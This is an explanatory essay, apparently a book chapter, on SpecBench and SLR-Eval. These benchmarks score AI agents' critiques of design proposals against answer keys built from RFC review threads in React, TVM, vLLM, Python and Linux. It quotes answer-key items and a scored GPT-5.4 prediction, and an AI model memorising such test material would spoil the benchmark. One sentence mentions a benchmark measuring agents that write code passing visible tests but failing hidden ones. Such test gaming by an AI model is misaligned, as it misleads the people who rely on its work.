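A React team RFC should have fewer obvious gaps than the Kubernetes gang scheduling proposal did, because colleagues have already spent months looking for them. Public commenters mostly raise problems that the team had already considered and accepted, or that it couldn't see because they affect other people's code.

An agent would have difficulty judging the team's compromises because the reasons for them are largely in private discussions. It would also have few precedents to learn from, since the repository contained at most a dozen merged RFCs in February 2020, the date of the case below.

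React 18 is an extreme example of a proposal published late in the design process. In RFC 212, dated 23 March 2022, the team called its proposal for the release "closer to an 'intent to ship'". People had discussed the designs in a working group for a year and had been trying parts of them in experimental releases since 2018. The team asked for one last round of feedback and released React 18 six days later. SLR-Eval includes a companion proposal on Suspense, a feature that shows a placeholder while part of a page loads. An answer key made only from that proposal's pull request would leave out any objections people had already raised in the working group.

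React threads also appear to change proposals less. The eight answer keys that Hamblin and colleagues made for React contain 137 deficiency items and 112 revision items. Five of the eight have fewer revisions than deficiencies, including Server Components, which has 22 revisions and 35 deficiencies. Most of the Kubernetes keys have at least as many revisions as deficiencies. Late publication is only one possible explanation, because one change can produce several items and vLLM's keys also tend to have fewer revisions than deficiencies.

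Hamblin and colleagues equate a perfect score with the collective judgement of "expert human maintainers". That description suits Kubernetes, where people with the power to hold up a proposal write many of the objections. It suits React less well, because when the React team publishes an RFC, the maintainers are the authors and many of the critics are people who build things with React. The benchmark's May version also referred to expert maintainers, but defined the original contributors as anyone in the thread who raised a concern or made a suggestion. The reviewers' high average number of commits doesn't show whether React's critics are expert maintainers, because it covers all seven projects and a few very active people can raise an average a lot.

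Many of these critics are nevertheless experts, including authors of other libraries. Someone who maintains a data library may know better than the React team how a new interface will work with that library. But these critics can't accept or reject the proposal. The deficiency items in a React answer key therefore include many worries raised by users, while the revision items show what the team was willing to do about them. SLR-Eval's prompt tells the agent that it is an expert maintainer of the project, which may lead it to look for the wrong kind of problem.

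### useMutableSource and torn pages

Brian Vaughn of the React team proposed useMutableSource in RFC 147 in February 2020. The RFC's answer key has 22 deficiency items and 23 revision items, so in this case reviewers' objections led to a good number of decisions.

React renders a page by running the code of its components to work out what the page should show. React originally rendered each update in one go, which could make the page freeze. An experimental version called Concurrent Mode could pause a long render to respond to a click, then continue.

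React keeps its own data consistent during such a pause. But many applications keep data outside React, for example in a central store managed by the Redux library, and other code can change that data while React is paused. Suppose one component shows the number of unread messages and another lists them. If a message arrives after React has rendered the first component but before it renders the second, the page shows a count of three while the list has four messages, an inconsistency React developers call tearing.

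*useSubscription and useMutableSource tearing and deopt behavior*, an explanation written shortly before the RFC, compares two hooks (functions that give a component access to a React feature). With the existing hook, useSubscription, React couldn't detect a change during the render, so it displayed the torn page and corrected it a moment later. With useMutableSource, React would detect the change and, if necessary, restart the render before showing anything.

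In the accepted design, a library gives React three functions. The first returns a version, which can be any value that changes whenever the data changes. The second returns a snapshot, a fixed copy of the part of the data that a component needs. The third lets React subscribe to changes in that part.

When a new component reads the data, React checks whether another component has already read it during the same render. If one has, and the data's version has changed since then, React abandons the render and starts again. If this is the first read, React looks for updates that it has scheduled but not yet carried out. The render can safely use the new data only if it will include those updates. A more urgent render would leave them out, so other components on the page would still show the old data.

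React needs the version as well as the list of scheduled updates. Suppose the components already on a page subscribe only to a user's name. A new component reads the user's friends list, React pauses, and the friends list changes. No component has subscribed to the friends list yet, so React schedules no update. When a second new component reads the friends list, React can detect the change only by checking the version.

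### Redux and the cost to users

A partly revised draft by React (2020) differs from the accepted text in several ways. In the draft, React looks for scheduled updates before checking the version, and the accepted text reverses this order. The draft's examples also pass the version function inside an object, although its formal definition passes the function directly. The accepted text fixes this mismatch.

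The biggest addition is about Redux. In the draft's example, a component used the new hook to read the Redux store directly. The accepted text explains that Redux users would probably never do this and sketches how Redux could use the hook inside its own useSelector function.

The sketch also shows that the design would make more work for those users. A programmer gives useSelector a small function, called a selector, that picks out the data a component needs. A selector written inside the component is a new function on every render. In the RFC's design, a new function makes React subscribe again and can force it to restart the render because the stored snapshot may no longer be right. Programmers would have to wrap their selectors in another hook, useCallback, to keep the same function from one render to the next. People objected in the thread, but the requirement remained in the accepted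 text.

The authors themselves noted another limitation, which is that the hook doesn't work with observables (objects that send out new values over time) because they have no version number. Adding a version during a render could leak memory. The RFC's only unresolved question was whether other common sources of data would also be unsupported. Neither text has the "Drawbacks" section from React's template, so the first draft probably lacked one too. An agent could find this omission just by checking the text against the template, as with the blanks in the Kubernetes form.

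Some of the review took place outside the RFC. The proposal links to React's *useMutableSource hook*, a separate pull request for the code. In March, Andrew Clark, who had announced the RFC process, wrote tests that the new hook failed. bvaughn (2020), in *useMutableSource*, fixed one of the failures, left two for later and noted that some temporary tearing was still possible. The hook was meant to prevent tearing, so these were serious problems. Clark found them by testing working code, which an agent that reads the first draft does not have unless it writes some. An answer key made from the RFC thread may leave these problems out.

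### An accepted design withdrawn

The React team decided in 2021 to replace useMutableSource, a hook that was still experimental. The team's statement to the React 18 working group, quoted in Clojurians Log's *cljsrn 2021-09-06* (2021), gave two reasons. The team had changed its overall approach to concurrent rendering, and members of the group had reported flaws in the hook's interface that made it hard for library maintainers to adopt.

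According to a note on React's *Introducing Concurrent Mode (Experimental)*, the team abandoned Concurrent Mode as a separate mode in React 18. React now renders concurrently only when a program uses features that need it.

With the replacement hook, described in React's *useSyncExternalStore*, a library supplies a way to subscribe and a way to take a snapshot, but no version. React handles every change to the outside data synchronously, without pausing. Redux users no longer have to keep their selectors stable. This Week In React's *React 18 milestone* reported that the library connecting Redux to React was adopting the new hook. React also published a package that provides the same interface in any older version that supports hooks.

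A disadvantage of the new hook is that its updates are synchronous, so React can't divide a long render into short pieces to keep the page responsive, a technique called time slicing. *Why useSyncExternalStore Is Not Used in Jotai* (2023) gives this as the reason that Jotai, another library for managing data, doesn't use the hook. Noah explained in *Remove useMutableSource* that the old hook stayed in React's code until Meta had deleted its last internal use of it.

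Rust and Kubernetes developers also changed designs after accepting them, but here the React team abandoned the accepted design. SLR-Eval still treats that design as the correct answer and deducts credit for predictions that contradict it. An agent that recommended synchronous updates in response to the 2020 draft would probably have earned nothing for anticipating React's eventual solution, and it could have lost points. Current models' training data very likely included text about useSyncExternalStore, so an agent that recalls the eventual solution may score lower.

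The answer key can be defended against the first of the team's reasons as the best judgement available at the time. Reviewers in early 2020 couldn't know that the team would change its approach to rendering, and the agent is supposed to work with the same information they had, so it would be unfair to mark either against a decision from 2021. This defence is weaker against the second reason. The need for stable selectors was very likely one of the flaws that the working group reported, since the replacement removed it. People had pointed out that problem in 2020, but the team accepted the design anyway.

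So a team's decision to accept a design doesn't show that the design was right. Here, the objection about selectors has held up better than the decision to accept the requirement. An agent that raised that objection found a real problem, while an agent that reproduced the accepted design only predicted what React's maintainers would choose that year. The withdrawal doesn't prove that the maintainers chose badly, though, because useMutableSource was meant to preserve a benefit that its replacement lacks.

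A test-builder could check which accepted decisions the project later reversed and remove the penalty for contradicting them. This would work for a proposal from 2020. But a model is least likely to have seen the newest proposals in training, and nobody yet knows which of their decisions will last.

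## TVM, vLLM, Python and Linux: reviews spread over forums, issues and mailing lists

Rust, Kubernetes and React developers put a proposal and most of the public argument about it in one pull request. In TVM, vLLM, Python and Linux, reviewers also comment on forums, in chat channels, on the code or by email. A researcher who collects only one of these sources may miss objections, or may mistake an already corrected draft for the original.

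### TVM: a forum thread, then a pull request

Apache TVM is a compiler that takes a machine-learning model written in a common framework and produces code for a particular processor, such as a specialised AI chip. The project expands RFC as "Request for Change", but its RFCs are design proposals like those of the other projects.

Until 2021, authors posted proposals on the TVM forum, discussed them there and went ahead if nobody objected. The threads soon dropped off the forum's front page, and few people found them again. hogepodge (2021), in *[RFC] Update RFC Process*, suggested that authors also submit a formal document to a repository. The change received 18 votes to accept and took effect.

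Under the process in the README of TVM's RFC repository, an author raises an idea on the forum and opens a pull request during or after the discussion. A committer (someone with write access to the code) who works on that part of the compiler approves and merges the document, then usually guides its implementation. The README contains no mention of a vote or a fixed comment period, so one committer's approval can settle the accepted design, whereas a Rust team needs several members to sign off.

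Under Apache TVM's *TVM Community Guidelines*, strategic decisions such as adding a module or replacing the codebase need at least three votes in favour and twice as many for as against. *[pre-RFC] Process RFCs*, a proposal about changes to the project's own rules, called for a clear acceptance decision in place of "soft-consensus" on the mailing list or GitHub. For an ordinary RFC, though, someone building a test may have to work out from the tone of a thread whether people agreed to a change or just stopped arguing.

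The pull requests are good records. As in Rust, authors must not squash commits or overwrite the history, so the first submitted text survives. The project also copies comments to an Apache mailing list, so if someone later edits or deletes a comment, the emailed copy should still have the original wording. For example, a comment by leandron on RFC 102 is in a public mail archive with a link back to GitHub.

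### What happens before the pull request

Researchers are most likely to miss part of a review when it took place on the forum. Some authors post a "pre-RFC" there, collect comments for a week or so and add clarifications before they open the pull request. The first version in the repository is then already a revision of the forum post. A test that starts from the pull request leaves out the problems that forum readers found and the author fixed, which may well have been the most obvious ones.

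In 2021, people discussed whether an RFC should link back to its forum thread or stand alone. The README allows a link, but the pull request must describe the whole final design. This rule is sensible for programmers who will build the feature but less useful for reconstructing a review, because an author who changed the design after criticism has to describe only the new design.

SLR-Eval identifies each TVM task by its pull request and gives the agent earlier RFC pull requests but no forum threads. Apache TVM's list of RFC discussions includes a thread on how to describe target hardware with 61 replies and a pre-RFC for a tool called TVM Explorer with 35. Other threads, including a proposal to integrate Marvell's accelerator, have no replies.

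The silence fits comaniac's warning in the *[RFC] Update RFC Process* thread that usually only the people working on a module can give useful feedback about it, and that they may not reply in time. If that is right, even a busy TVM thread may contain the views of only two or three people who know the relevant code, and a lack of objections doesn't imply approval.

Another participant in the same thread pointed out that authors often need to write a prototype before an RFC, because a change that affects many parts of the compiler is hard to discuss without one. hogepodge agreed that prototypes were essential. So some TVM authors had tried out their designs before posting a first draft, and reviewers could sometimes look at the prototype too.

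### The accelerator interface

One of SLR-Eval's ten TVM tasks is the Universal Modular Accelerator Interface, a proposal from March 2022. An accelerator is a chip built for a narrow kind of work, such as multiplying the large matrices in a neural network. TVM already let hardware makers plug in their own code generators, and its forum has separate threads about doing this for products from Arm, Marvell and others. The proposal was for a common interface, so that each maker would need to learn less of the compiler and write less code.

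Whether one interface suits many chips depends on how those chips differ. A reviewer would want to know what went wrong in earlier integrations and which parts of the compiler each chip maker had to work around. An agent can learn some of this from the existing code, which contains the integrations that succeeded. The forum threads may also cover failed attempts and chip makers who gave up. It would be fair to give the agent any threads from before March 2022, because a human reviewer could have read them at the time.

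### The lighter process

In August 2025, TVM developers discussed replacing the 2021 process. In *Proposal*, Hzfengsy argued that a pull request to a separate repository was too cumbersome for the pace of AI development. Hzfengsy proposed that authors instead discuss an idea on the forum, open an issue from a template in the main TVM repository once the idea had matured, and link all the code to that issue.

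Three people replied, all in favour. One asked whether the RFC repository would become a read-only archive, and nobody answered. Unlike in 2021, nobody called a vote in the thread.

Nobody had merged an RFC into the repository since well before the 2025 discussion. In March 2026 its newest commit, which added an RFC about Android's neural-network interface, was 18 months old, and the README still didn't describe the lighter process. The newest TVM proposal in SLR-Eval dates from April 2023.

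This weakens the argument that RFC threads steadily supply fresh test material, at least for a single project. Anyone building a test from recent TVM reviews would have to look in forum threads and issues. Individual reviews are easy to find there but harder to turn into a consistent set of tasks, because the first draft could be a forum post, an issue or something in between.

### vLLM: an RFC is an issue

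vLLM developers already work much as Hzfengsy suggested. vLLM is a server program that runs language models for many users at once. Its RFCs are GitHub issues with a label, in the same repository as the code and the bug reports.

Under vLLM's *Collaboration Policy*, anyone proposing a major feature should first open an issue with the RFC template and explain the motivation, the problem, the alternatives and the proposed change. The author then posts the issue in a contributors' Slack channel and asks committers and the people responsible for that area for feedback. If a feature attracts a lot of interest, the committers nominate someone to help with the RFC and code review.

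Under an older version of vLLM's contribution guide, committers expected an RFC for major architectural changes of more than 500 lines, not counting tests and a few other kinds of file. They would tag pull requests without one "rfc-required" and might not review them. An author who got that tag would be writing the design document after most of the code.

Using issues keeps the public discussion in one place, where anyone can find it by its label. The proposal is the first post of the issue, which the author can edit at any time. GitHub keeps the earlier versions, but they have no commit messages, so it is harder to tell which comment led to which change. Comments in Slack are lost to researchers unless someone copies them into the issue.

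### Automatic prefix caching

A vLLM review can move away from the place where it started, as happened with issue 2614 from January 2024. The issue proposed automatic prefix caching, a way to avoid processing the same text twice.

A language model has to process every token (a word or part of a word) in a prompt before answering it. The server stores intermediate results for each token in what is known as the KV cache, because the model needs them for all the tokens that follow. Many prompts start with the same text. For example, a company's chatbot may put the same two pages of instructions before every customer's question. Without caching across requests, the server processes those two pages again each time.

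vLLM could already reuse the beginning of a prompt, but only if the user marked it. Under the new design the server would find shared beginnings by itself. It divides the KV cache into blocks, each covering a fixed number of tokens, and gives every block a hash, which is a number computed from the block's tokens and all the tokens before it. In the example from vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the third block of a sentence contains the words "laughed in the distance", and its hash also depends on the eight words that come earlier. The earlier words matter because the stored results for a token depend on everything before it.

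When a new prompt arrives, the server computes its hashes, looks them up in a table, and reuses the stored block for any hash it finds. Suppose a block holds 16 tokens and two prompts share 1,000 tokens of instructions, followed by different questions of 50 tokens each. The shared part fills 62 complete blocks, or 992 tokens. The server reuses those and processes only the remaining 58 tokens of the second prompt. It can't reuse the last eight tokens of the instructions because they are in a block with the start of the question, and the server shares only full blocks of identical text.

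The server also needs a rule for which blocks to remove when it needs room. In *Add Automatic Prefix Caching* (SageMoore, 2024), the pull request that implemented the proposal, the server never removes a block that a running request is using. It removes whichever other block has gone unused for longest. If several have gone unused for equally long, it removes the one with the most text before it. This tie-break makes sense because fewer prompts are likely to share a long beginning than a short one.

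### Eight deficiencies and two revisions

KubeStellar's *vllm*, a machine-written summary, puts the number of comments on the issue at 17. Hamblin and colleagues drew eight deficiency criteria and two revision criteria from the review. Under their rules, a suggestion becomes a revision criterion only if participants settle on it, and an unresolved problem gets no revision criterion. In one vLLM answer key, for instance, they deleted a criterion that required an output mechanism because reviewers had only suggested the mechanism.

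Most of the eight problems therefore probably had no agreed solution in the thread, although one revision can resolve several deficiencies. A likely reason is that work moved to the pull request, where people could ask about the design. SageMoore opened it on 5 February, within weeks of the proposal, and zhuohan123 approved it on 2 March.

They did so almost at once. On 6 February, robertgshaw2-redhat asked SageMoore where the code passed the model information about which parts of a prompt were already in the cache. Without that information, requests could share memory, but the model would still process the whole prompt, so the feature would serve only half its purpose. Ten days later, mgoin replied that the team had dealt with the problem. The problem was serious and its resolution clear, but both are recorded in the code review.

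Other readers asked about the feature's scope. One asked how it differed from the sharing described in the original vLLM paper, and robertgshaw2-redhat replied that the older mechanism shared results within one request, while the new one shared them between requests. Another asked whether the server would also cache its own answers, so that a later turn in a conversation could reuse the earlier turns. A third asked about scheduling requests by how much of their text was already in the cache. The last two questions got no reply in the pull request.

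At least one objection was mistaken. A reader asked why the hash ignored a block's position, since the model processes the same words differently at different points in the text. The hash covers every token from the start of the prompt, so it already accounts for position. Anyone turning threads into answer keys has to understand the design well enough to leave out such mistakes.

Merging the pull request closed the issue, so nobody had to record what came of each objection. This practice may explain why vLLM's eight answer keys contain 80 deficiency criteria but only 54 revision criteria, compared with 904 and 822 across the whole benchmark.

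### Problems that appeared later

Some weaknesses of the design came up elsewhere, long after the issue had closed. Eight months after the first RFC, llsj14 (2024), in *[RFC]: Pinned Caching with Automatic Prefix Caching*, pointed out that removing the least recently used blocks may throw away text that a user expects to need again, and proposed keeping chosen blocks for a set time.

Participants in *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, a thread on vLLM's forum, discussed what happens when two different texts have the same hash. The server could then use the stored results from one person's prompt to answer another's, which might produce a wrong answer or even reveal private information. A stronger hash function, SHA-256, makes such collisions extremely unlikely. One participant found that hashing 50,000 tokens took 3.64 milliseconds with SHA-256 instead of 0.83.

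vLLM adopted SHA-256 as the default in version 0.11. The hash can now also include a secret value that keeps the caches of different customers apart, and the identity of any adapter, a small add-on that changes how a model behaves. The same words produce different stored results under different adapters, so a hash based on the words alone isn't enough.

An expert or an agent who read the January 2024 proposal carefully could have thought of any of these problems. SLR-Eval treats the issue as the review record, so an agent would get credit only for problems that someone had also raised in the issue. A test-builder could add the linked pull request, the forum and later RFCs to the record, but the answer key would then include problems that people found by running the feature for a year, so the test would no longer be about judging a first draft.

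### Python: a formal decision, with the argument elsewhere

Python's process is much older. PEP 1, which defines it, dates from June 2000. An author who isn't a core developer needs a sponsor, normally a core developer, who guides the proposal. The author submits the text to a GitHub repository, where editors check its form and give it a number. The main discussion takes place on the Python forum, though older proposals were discussed on mailing lists. The Steering Council, five people elected by the core developers, then accepts or rejects the PEP or appoints a delegate to decide.

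This leaves a good record of the decision. Git preserves the versions of the text, and a PEP's header usually links to the discussion and the announcement of the result. Authors also write a section explaining why ideas were rejected, so a test-builder can often find out how an objection was resolved without reading hundreds of messages. However, the author may describe a rejected alternative less persuasively than its supporters did.

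Python's discussions are as scattered as vLLM's, but its eight answer keys have 95 deficiency criteria and 85 revision criteria, about the same ratio as the whole benchmark. So scattered discussion alone doesn't explain vLLM's missing revisions. It probably helps that a Python author has to present a finished text for someone to accept or reject.

The agent's workspace contains earlier issues and pull requests from the PEP repository, but much of the discussion there is likely to be about wording and procedure. The agent doesn't see the arguments on the forum and the mailing lists, from which it could learn what Python's developers care about.

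PEP 618, which proposed a length check for `zip`, has six criteria, the fewest of any proposal in SLR-Eval. Python 3.10 added the check as an option, `strict=True`, which raises an error if the inputs differ in length. Python developers often discuss an idea before it has a PEP number, so they may have settled some questions before the first draft.

PEP 618 has so few criteria that each is worth, on average, a sixth of the task's score, compared with a seventieth for Kubernetes gang scheduling. Both tasks count equally in the final result. If the researchers overlooked one good objection in a mailing-list message, the effect on the PEP 618 score would be large.

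### Linux: proposals that contain code

Linux developers review changes by email. An author sends a patch series, a numbered set of messages that each contain one change to the code, usually with a cover letter that explains the whole series. Reviewers reply, often directly below the line they object to. The author then sends new versions until the maintainer of that part of the system accepts the series or people lose interest. An author who wants comments on an unfinished idea can put "RFC" in the subject line, but even these messages normally contain code.

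Public archives keep this mail, and nobody can edit a message after sending it, so there is little doubt about what the first version was. Matching a complaint to its correction is harder, because a new version often starts a new thread. Cover letters help, because authors usually list in them what they changed since the previous version.

One of SLR-Eval's eight Linux tasks is an October 2023 patch series that delays freezing CPU partial slabs. Linux allocates small pieces of memory from larger blocks called slabs. Each processor keeps a reserve of partly used slabs, and freezing a slab marks it as belonging to that processor. Linux used to freeze a slab when it entered the reserve. The series delays this until the processor starts taking memory from the slab, which avoids unnecessary work.

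A reviewer of this change has to ask whether a slab can safely stay unfrozen while another processor returns memory to it. This is a design question, but the answer depends on the exact order of operations in the code, so in this case reviewing the specification is almost the same as reviewing the implementation.

The test therefore depends on what the agent gets to read. Hamblin and colleagues identify the task by its patch series and put the full text of the initial proposal into the prompt, which could mean the cover letter alone or the patches as well. If the prompt includes the patches, the agent is partly doing code review, and it can apply them to its copy of Linux and test them. If it includes only the cover letter, the agent has less information than the original reviewers had, and the answer key may include objections to lines it never saw.

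The researchers present SLR-Eval as a test of whether a specification is sound before implementation. The Linux proposals meet that description only in the sense that nobody had accepted the code yet. Some also look more like ordinary patches than designs, such as one that adds support for a hardware connection on a particular Texas Instruments chip.

The Linux workspaces contain no earlier discussions because the researchers did not include mailing-list archives. Even so, agents' average scores on Linux tied with those on React for the highest of any project. If the prompts include the patches, one explanation may be that agents can find more concrete statements to check in code than in prose.

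## SpecBench: the first benchmark built from RFC threads

Hamblin and colleagues built SpecBench, the May 2026 version of their benchmark, from proposals that Kubernetes, React, Rust, TVM and vLLM had accepted after substantial discussion. The agent only had to list the deficiencies in the initial proposal, not suggest revisions or write code.

Several unrelated benchmarks have the same or nearly the same name. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it for 1,500 prompts that test whether a model follows the rules of a particular application, such as a storyteller for children. The SpecBench of Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) uses 30 programming tasks to measure the extent to which agents write code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. Spec-Bench, with a hyphen, comes from *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) and compares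 ways to make language models run faster.

*RepoMAS* (2026), a later paper on teams of agents, compares six existing benchmarks and marks SpecBench as the only one in which agents must recover missing requirements by themselves.

### Deciding which objections count most

One reviewer may worry about speed and another about compatibility with older versions, so an answer key taken straight from a thread depends partly on who commented. To reduce this effect, Hamblin and colleagues had a panel of language models rate each item in the key from 1 to 5. An item was "core" if its average rating was at least 3 and at least two thirds of the panel gave it 3 or more. All other items were "extended" and counted half as much.

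With three raters, for example, scores of 5, 5 and 2 would make an item core. Scores of 5, 2 and 2 average 3, but the item would be extended because only one rater thought it important.

The researchers called this a way to establish community consensus, but the raters were not members of the community. Some of their ratings for the Kubernetes gang scheduling proposal look questionable. They put 11 of the 15 items in the core group, including support for autoscalers, which the project left for a later proposal. The four extended items include why the feature needed two gates, which the developers later merged, and whether an application's groups could run independently of each other. An engineer would probably have put that last question near the top, since the answer determines what the feature does.

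### Criticisms that match nothing in the thread

Reviewers may have missed real problems, so Hamblin and colleagues treated a prediction that matched nothing in the key as unjudged, with no credit or penalty. They took this approach from information retrieval, the study of search engines, where researchers have faced the same difficulty for decades.

To test a search engine, researchers need a collection of documents, topics to search for, and people to judge which documents are relevant to each topic. A large collection may have half a million documents, too many to read for every topic. *Assessing relevance*, a section of a 2008 textbook, describes the standard solution, called pooling. Assessors read only the top results from several search engines, usually the ones being tested. The usual scoring methods then count every unread document as irrelevant.

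*How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (Zobel, 1998) checked how well this works, using data from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Comparisons between engines seemed reliable, but the assessors had probably never seen many of the relevant documents, so the engines appeared to find a larger share of them than they did.

Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, then tested what happens when judgements are much scarcer. They took three TREC collections and discarded the assessors' judgements at random, in steps, until only 1% remained. The usual scores fell, and the ranking of the engines changed. They proposed a new measure, bpref, which ignores unjudged documents:

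bpref = (1/R) × Σ (1 − n/R)

R is the number of documents that assessors judged relevant. The sum covers the relevant documents that the engine returned. For each one, n is the number of documents judged irrelevant that the engine ranked above it, counting only the first R of them.

Suppose assessors know of two relevant documents, A and B. A search engine returns an unread document, then A, then a document judged irrelevant, then another unread document, and finally B. If unread documents count as irrelevant, two of the five results are relevant, or 40%. For bpref, A scores 1 because no document judged irrelevant is above it, and B scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 because one is, so the average is 0.75. Adding ten more unread documents at the top of the list would lower the 40% but leave bpref unchanged.

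The new measure was robust to missing judgements. In the noisiest collection, it ranked the engines in nearly the same order until half the judgements were gone, and in another collection until only a quarter were left.

Unlike bpref, SpecBench never lowers a score because of a prediction. Under bpref, a search engine loses credit for returning documents that assessors have judged irrelevant. SpecBench's answer key contains only objections that reviewers raised, with no list of bad ones, so an agent could do well by listing every problem it could think of.

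To prevent this, Hamblin and colleagues limited the agent to 1.25 predictions per item in the key, rounded up, so a key with 10 items allows 13 predictions. They also pointed out that a longer list would overwhelm human experts in practice.

Under this limit, an unjudged prediction can still lower an agent's score, because it takes up a place on the list. An agent with 19 places and 15 items to find can use only four places for other problems before a perfect score becomes impossible. So an agent that found a dozen serious flaws the reviewers had missed would score lower if it reported them. The limit also reveals roughly how many objections the key contains, which no reviewer could have known when the proposal was new.

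Buckley and Voorhees also noted that a new kind of search engine might return bad documents that no assessor had seen, and bpref would not count them against it. They thought this was probably unimportant for the engines in their data but wanted more research. It is a bigger worry for SpecBench because the agents contributed nothing to the review threads, whereas search engines help choose the documents that assessors judge. An agent's unjudged predictions could be insights or nonsense.

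### Comparing objections in different words

Hamblin and colleagues split each item and each prediction into a subject (the part of the system), a predicate (what is wrong with it) and an impact (what could happen) so that they could match objections that were worded differently. An item and a prediction match only if they have the same subject and predicate, and the impact is only supporting evidence.

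GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as judges. Each compared the two lists twice, and a match counted if it appeared in at least three of the four results. A match therefore needed support from both models, and either could block it by rejecting it twice. GPT-5.4 was also one of the agents under test. It couldn't raise its own score without Sonnet's agreement, but in principle it could have been too strict with its competitors.

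The researchers measured the judges' consistency by comparing two results at a time and dividing the number of matches found in both by the number found in either. If one result has eight matches, another has seven, and six appear in both, the agreement is 6/9, or 0.67. High agreement would show that the judges were consistent, but they could still make the same mistakes.

Splitting up an objection can also lose part of it. Reviewers of the gang scheduling proposal questioned whether users should be able to set the timeout, and the original item in the answer key mentions this. The three-part version covers only when the timer starts, what it measures and what happens when it runs out. The judges saw only the three-part versions, so they had no direct way to recognise an agent's objection to user-set timeouts.

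### Scoring the gang scheduling review

Hamblin and colleagues published GPT-5.4's full result for this proposal. GPT-5.4 used all 19 predictions, and seven matched items in the key, all of them core. Those items concerned deadlocks between groups, the timeout, which fields can change, whether pods can refer to a Workload in another namespace (a separate area of the cluster), how pods join a group, the missing status information, and autoscalers.

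The match on the timeout looked like this:

| | Item in the answer key | GPT-5.4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The timeout setting | The timeout and the release of resources |
| Predicate | Unclear when the timer starts, what it covers and what happens when it expires | Promises that all pods release their resources, but ignores pods that have already started |
| Impact | Different schedulers could behave differently | Resources could leak, and part of a group could keep running |

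GPT-5.4's point earned full credit, although it is more specific than the reviewers' and covers only the last of their three questions. The agent had read the scheduler's code and noted that once some pods have started, there is no general way to make a whole group release all its resources.

Another prediction drew just as much on the code but got no credit. In the proposed design, pods wait for the rest of their group in a list that the scheduler keeps in memory. GPT-5.4's prediction was a question about what would happen to a half-assembled group if the scheduler restarted or a backup took over, because the list would be lost. It cited the file that holds the list and another Kubernetes proposal that contains a warning about the same kind of loss. The question seems reasonable for a system that has to survive crashes, but no item in the key covers it, so it wasn't judged. GPT-5.4 also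 reported, correctly, that the draft misspelled the name of the timeout field, and that prediction wasn't judged either.

The 11 core items were worth 1 point each and the 4 extended items 0.5 each, for a maximum of 13. GPT-5.4 matched 7 core items and no extended ones, so it scored 7/13, or 0.54. With equal weights, it would have scored 7/15, or 0.47.

One decision by the judges can change such a score noticeably. One of GPT-5.4's criticisms was that the draft didn't define what the scheduler reserves at each stage or where the all-or-nothing treatment of a group begins. The key has a similar item, based on helayoty's request for a section on reservations, rollback, timeouts and retries. The judges didn't match the two, perhaps because the item is about what users would see. If they had, the score would have been 8/13, or 0.62.

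The agent's misses are harder to explain by difficulty alone. It did not list preemption, one of the deepest problems in the review, as a separate deficiency, and mentioned it only in passing when criticizing deadlocks. It also said nothing about the nearly empty test plan, one of the easiest items in the key.

GPT-5.4 made its best use of the project's history on autoscalers. It found the review of an older Kubernetes proposal for the same feature, in which people had asked that the design not conflict with the autoscaler, which simulates the scheduler's decisions. The new draft still didn't explain how the feature would work with the autoscaler, and reviewers raised the problem again in 2025. An agent without access to the old discussions might not have known that this had been a concern before.

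### Results in May 2026

GPT-5.4 had the highest average across all tasks, at 44.4%, and two Claude agents had similar scores. GPT-5.4's lead over the second-best agent was largest on React (9.5 points) and vLLM (8.6). Hamblin and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex program and the Claude and Gemini models in their developers' programs, all with the default reasoning settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* is dated 5 March 2026, and OpenAI has released several newer models since.

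The paper's text gives neither the number of tasks nor a margin of error, so it is hard to know whether small differences between agents are meaningful. According to *Assessing relevance*, replacing one human assessor with another can change search engines' scores considerably but usually has little effect on which engine scores higher. If the same is true of SpecBench, the agents' ranking is more reliable than the 44.4% figure.

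Every agent did better on core items than on extended ones. The researchers considered this consistent with their design, in which core items reflect more agreement among experts. But the expert panel that sorted the items was made up of language models, and the agents were language models too. If models tend to find the same things important, an agent with a limited number of predictions is likely to favour the items that the panel rated highly. The gap could therefore exist even if human maintainers would have rated the items quite differently.

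### What the researchers still wanted to add

Hamblin and colleagues acknowledged gaps in this version and planned to add a second task, in which agents would write a corrected specification based on the deficiencies they found. They also wanted to test their own choices, including the limit on predictions, the double weight for core items, and the number and variety of judges, and to check whether the three-part matching gave the same results with other prompts and models. They hoped to add more agents and more projects, including Python, Linux and the compiler project LLVM.

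They also wanted proposals that projects had rejected, abandoned or heavily revised. In accepted proposals, every flaw was one the project could fix or live with. An agent good at finding such flaws may still fail to recognize when a design should not go ahead at all, which is perhaps the most valuable judgment a reviewer can make.

Their largest planned change was to bring in human experts to check the answer keys, judge matches, and estimate from a sample how many unjudged predictions were valid. The researchers would report how well the experts agreed with each other and with the models, using a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. In the textbook's example, two assessors agree on 370 of 400 documents, or 92.5%. Because both call most documents relevant, they would agree on 66.5% by chance, so kappa is (0.925 − 0.665) / (1 − 0.665), or about 0.78.

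A score of 44.4% is also difficult to interpret without a baseline from human experts. The gang scheduling key allows a rough comparison because it lists the reviewers credited with each item. The most active reviewer, sanposhiho, is credited with eight items, all of them core, which would score 8/13, or 0.62. Another reviewer, soltysh, is credited with three core items and one extended item, which would score 3.5/13, or 0.27. GPT-5.4's score of 0.54 falls between them. The comparison favours the humans because the key consists of their own objections, but it also disadvantages them because they had no reason to list every flaw they noticed, especially if a colleague had already raised it.

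## SLR-Eval: how a thread becomes a graded task

In SLR-Eval, the rewritten version of the benchmark, an agent that finds a problem must also propose a fix. Hamblin and colleagues rebuilt the answer keys for this version, removed the limit on predictions and began deducting credit for some wrong answers.

Ten of the 58 tasks come from TVM, and eight each come from Kubernetes, React, Rust, Python, vLLM and Linux. The oldest proposal is a Rust RFC from August 2014, and the newest are four Kubernetes proposals from September 2025. Each task is graded with its own rubric of yes-or-no criteria, which cover the deficiencies that reviewers raised and the revisions they settled on. The rubrics contain 904 deficiency criteria and 822 revision criteria in all. The median rubric has 28.5 criteria, and the largest, for a Kubernetes proposal about reporting device status, has 71.

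### Writing the criteria

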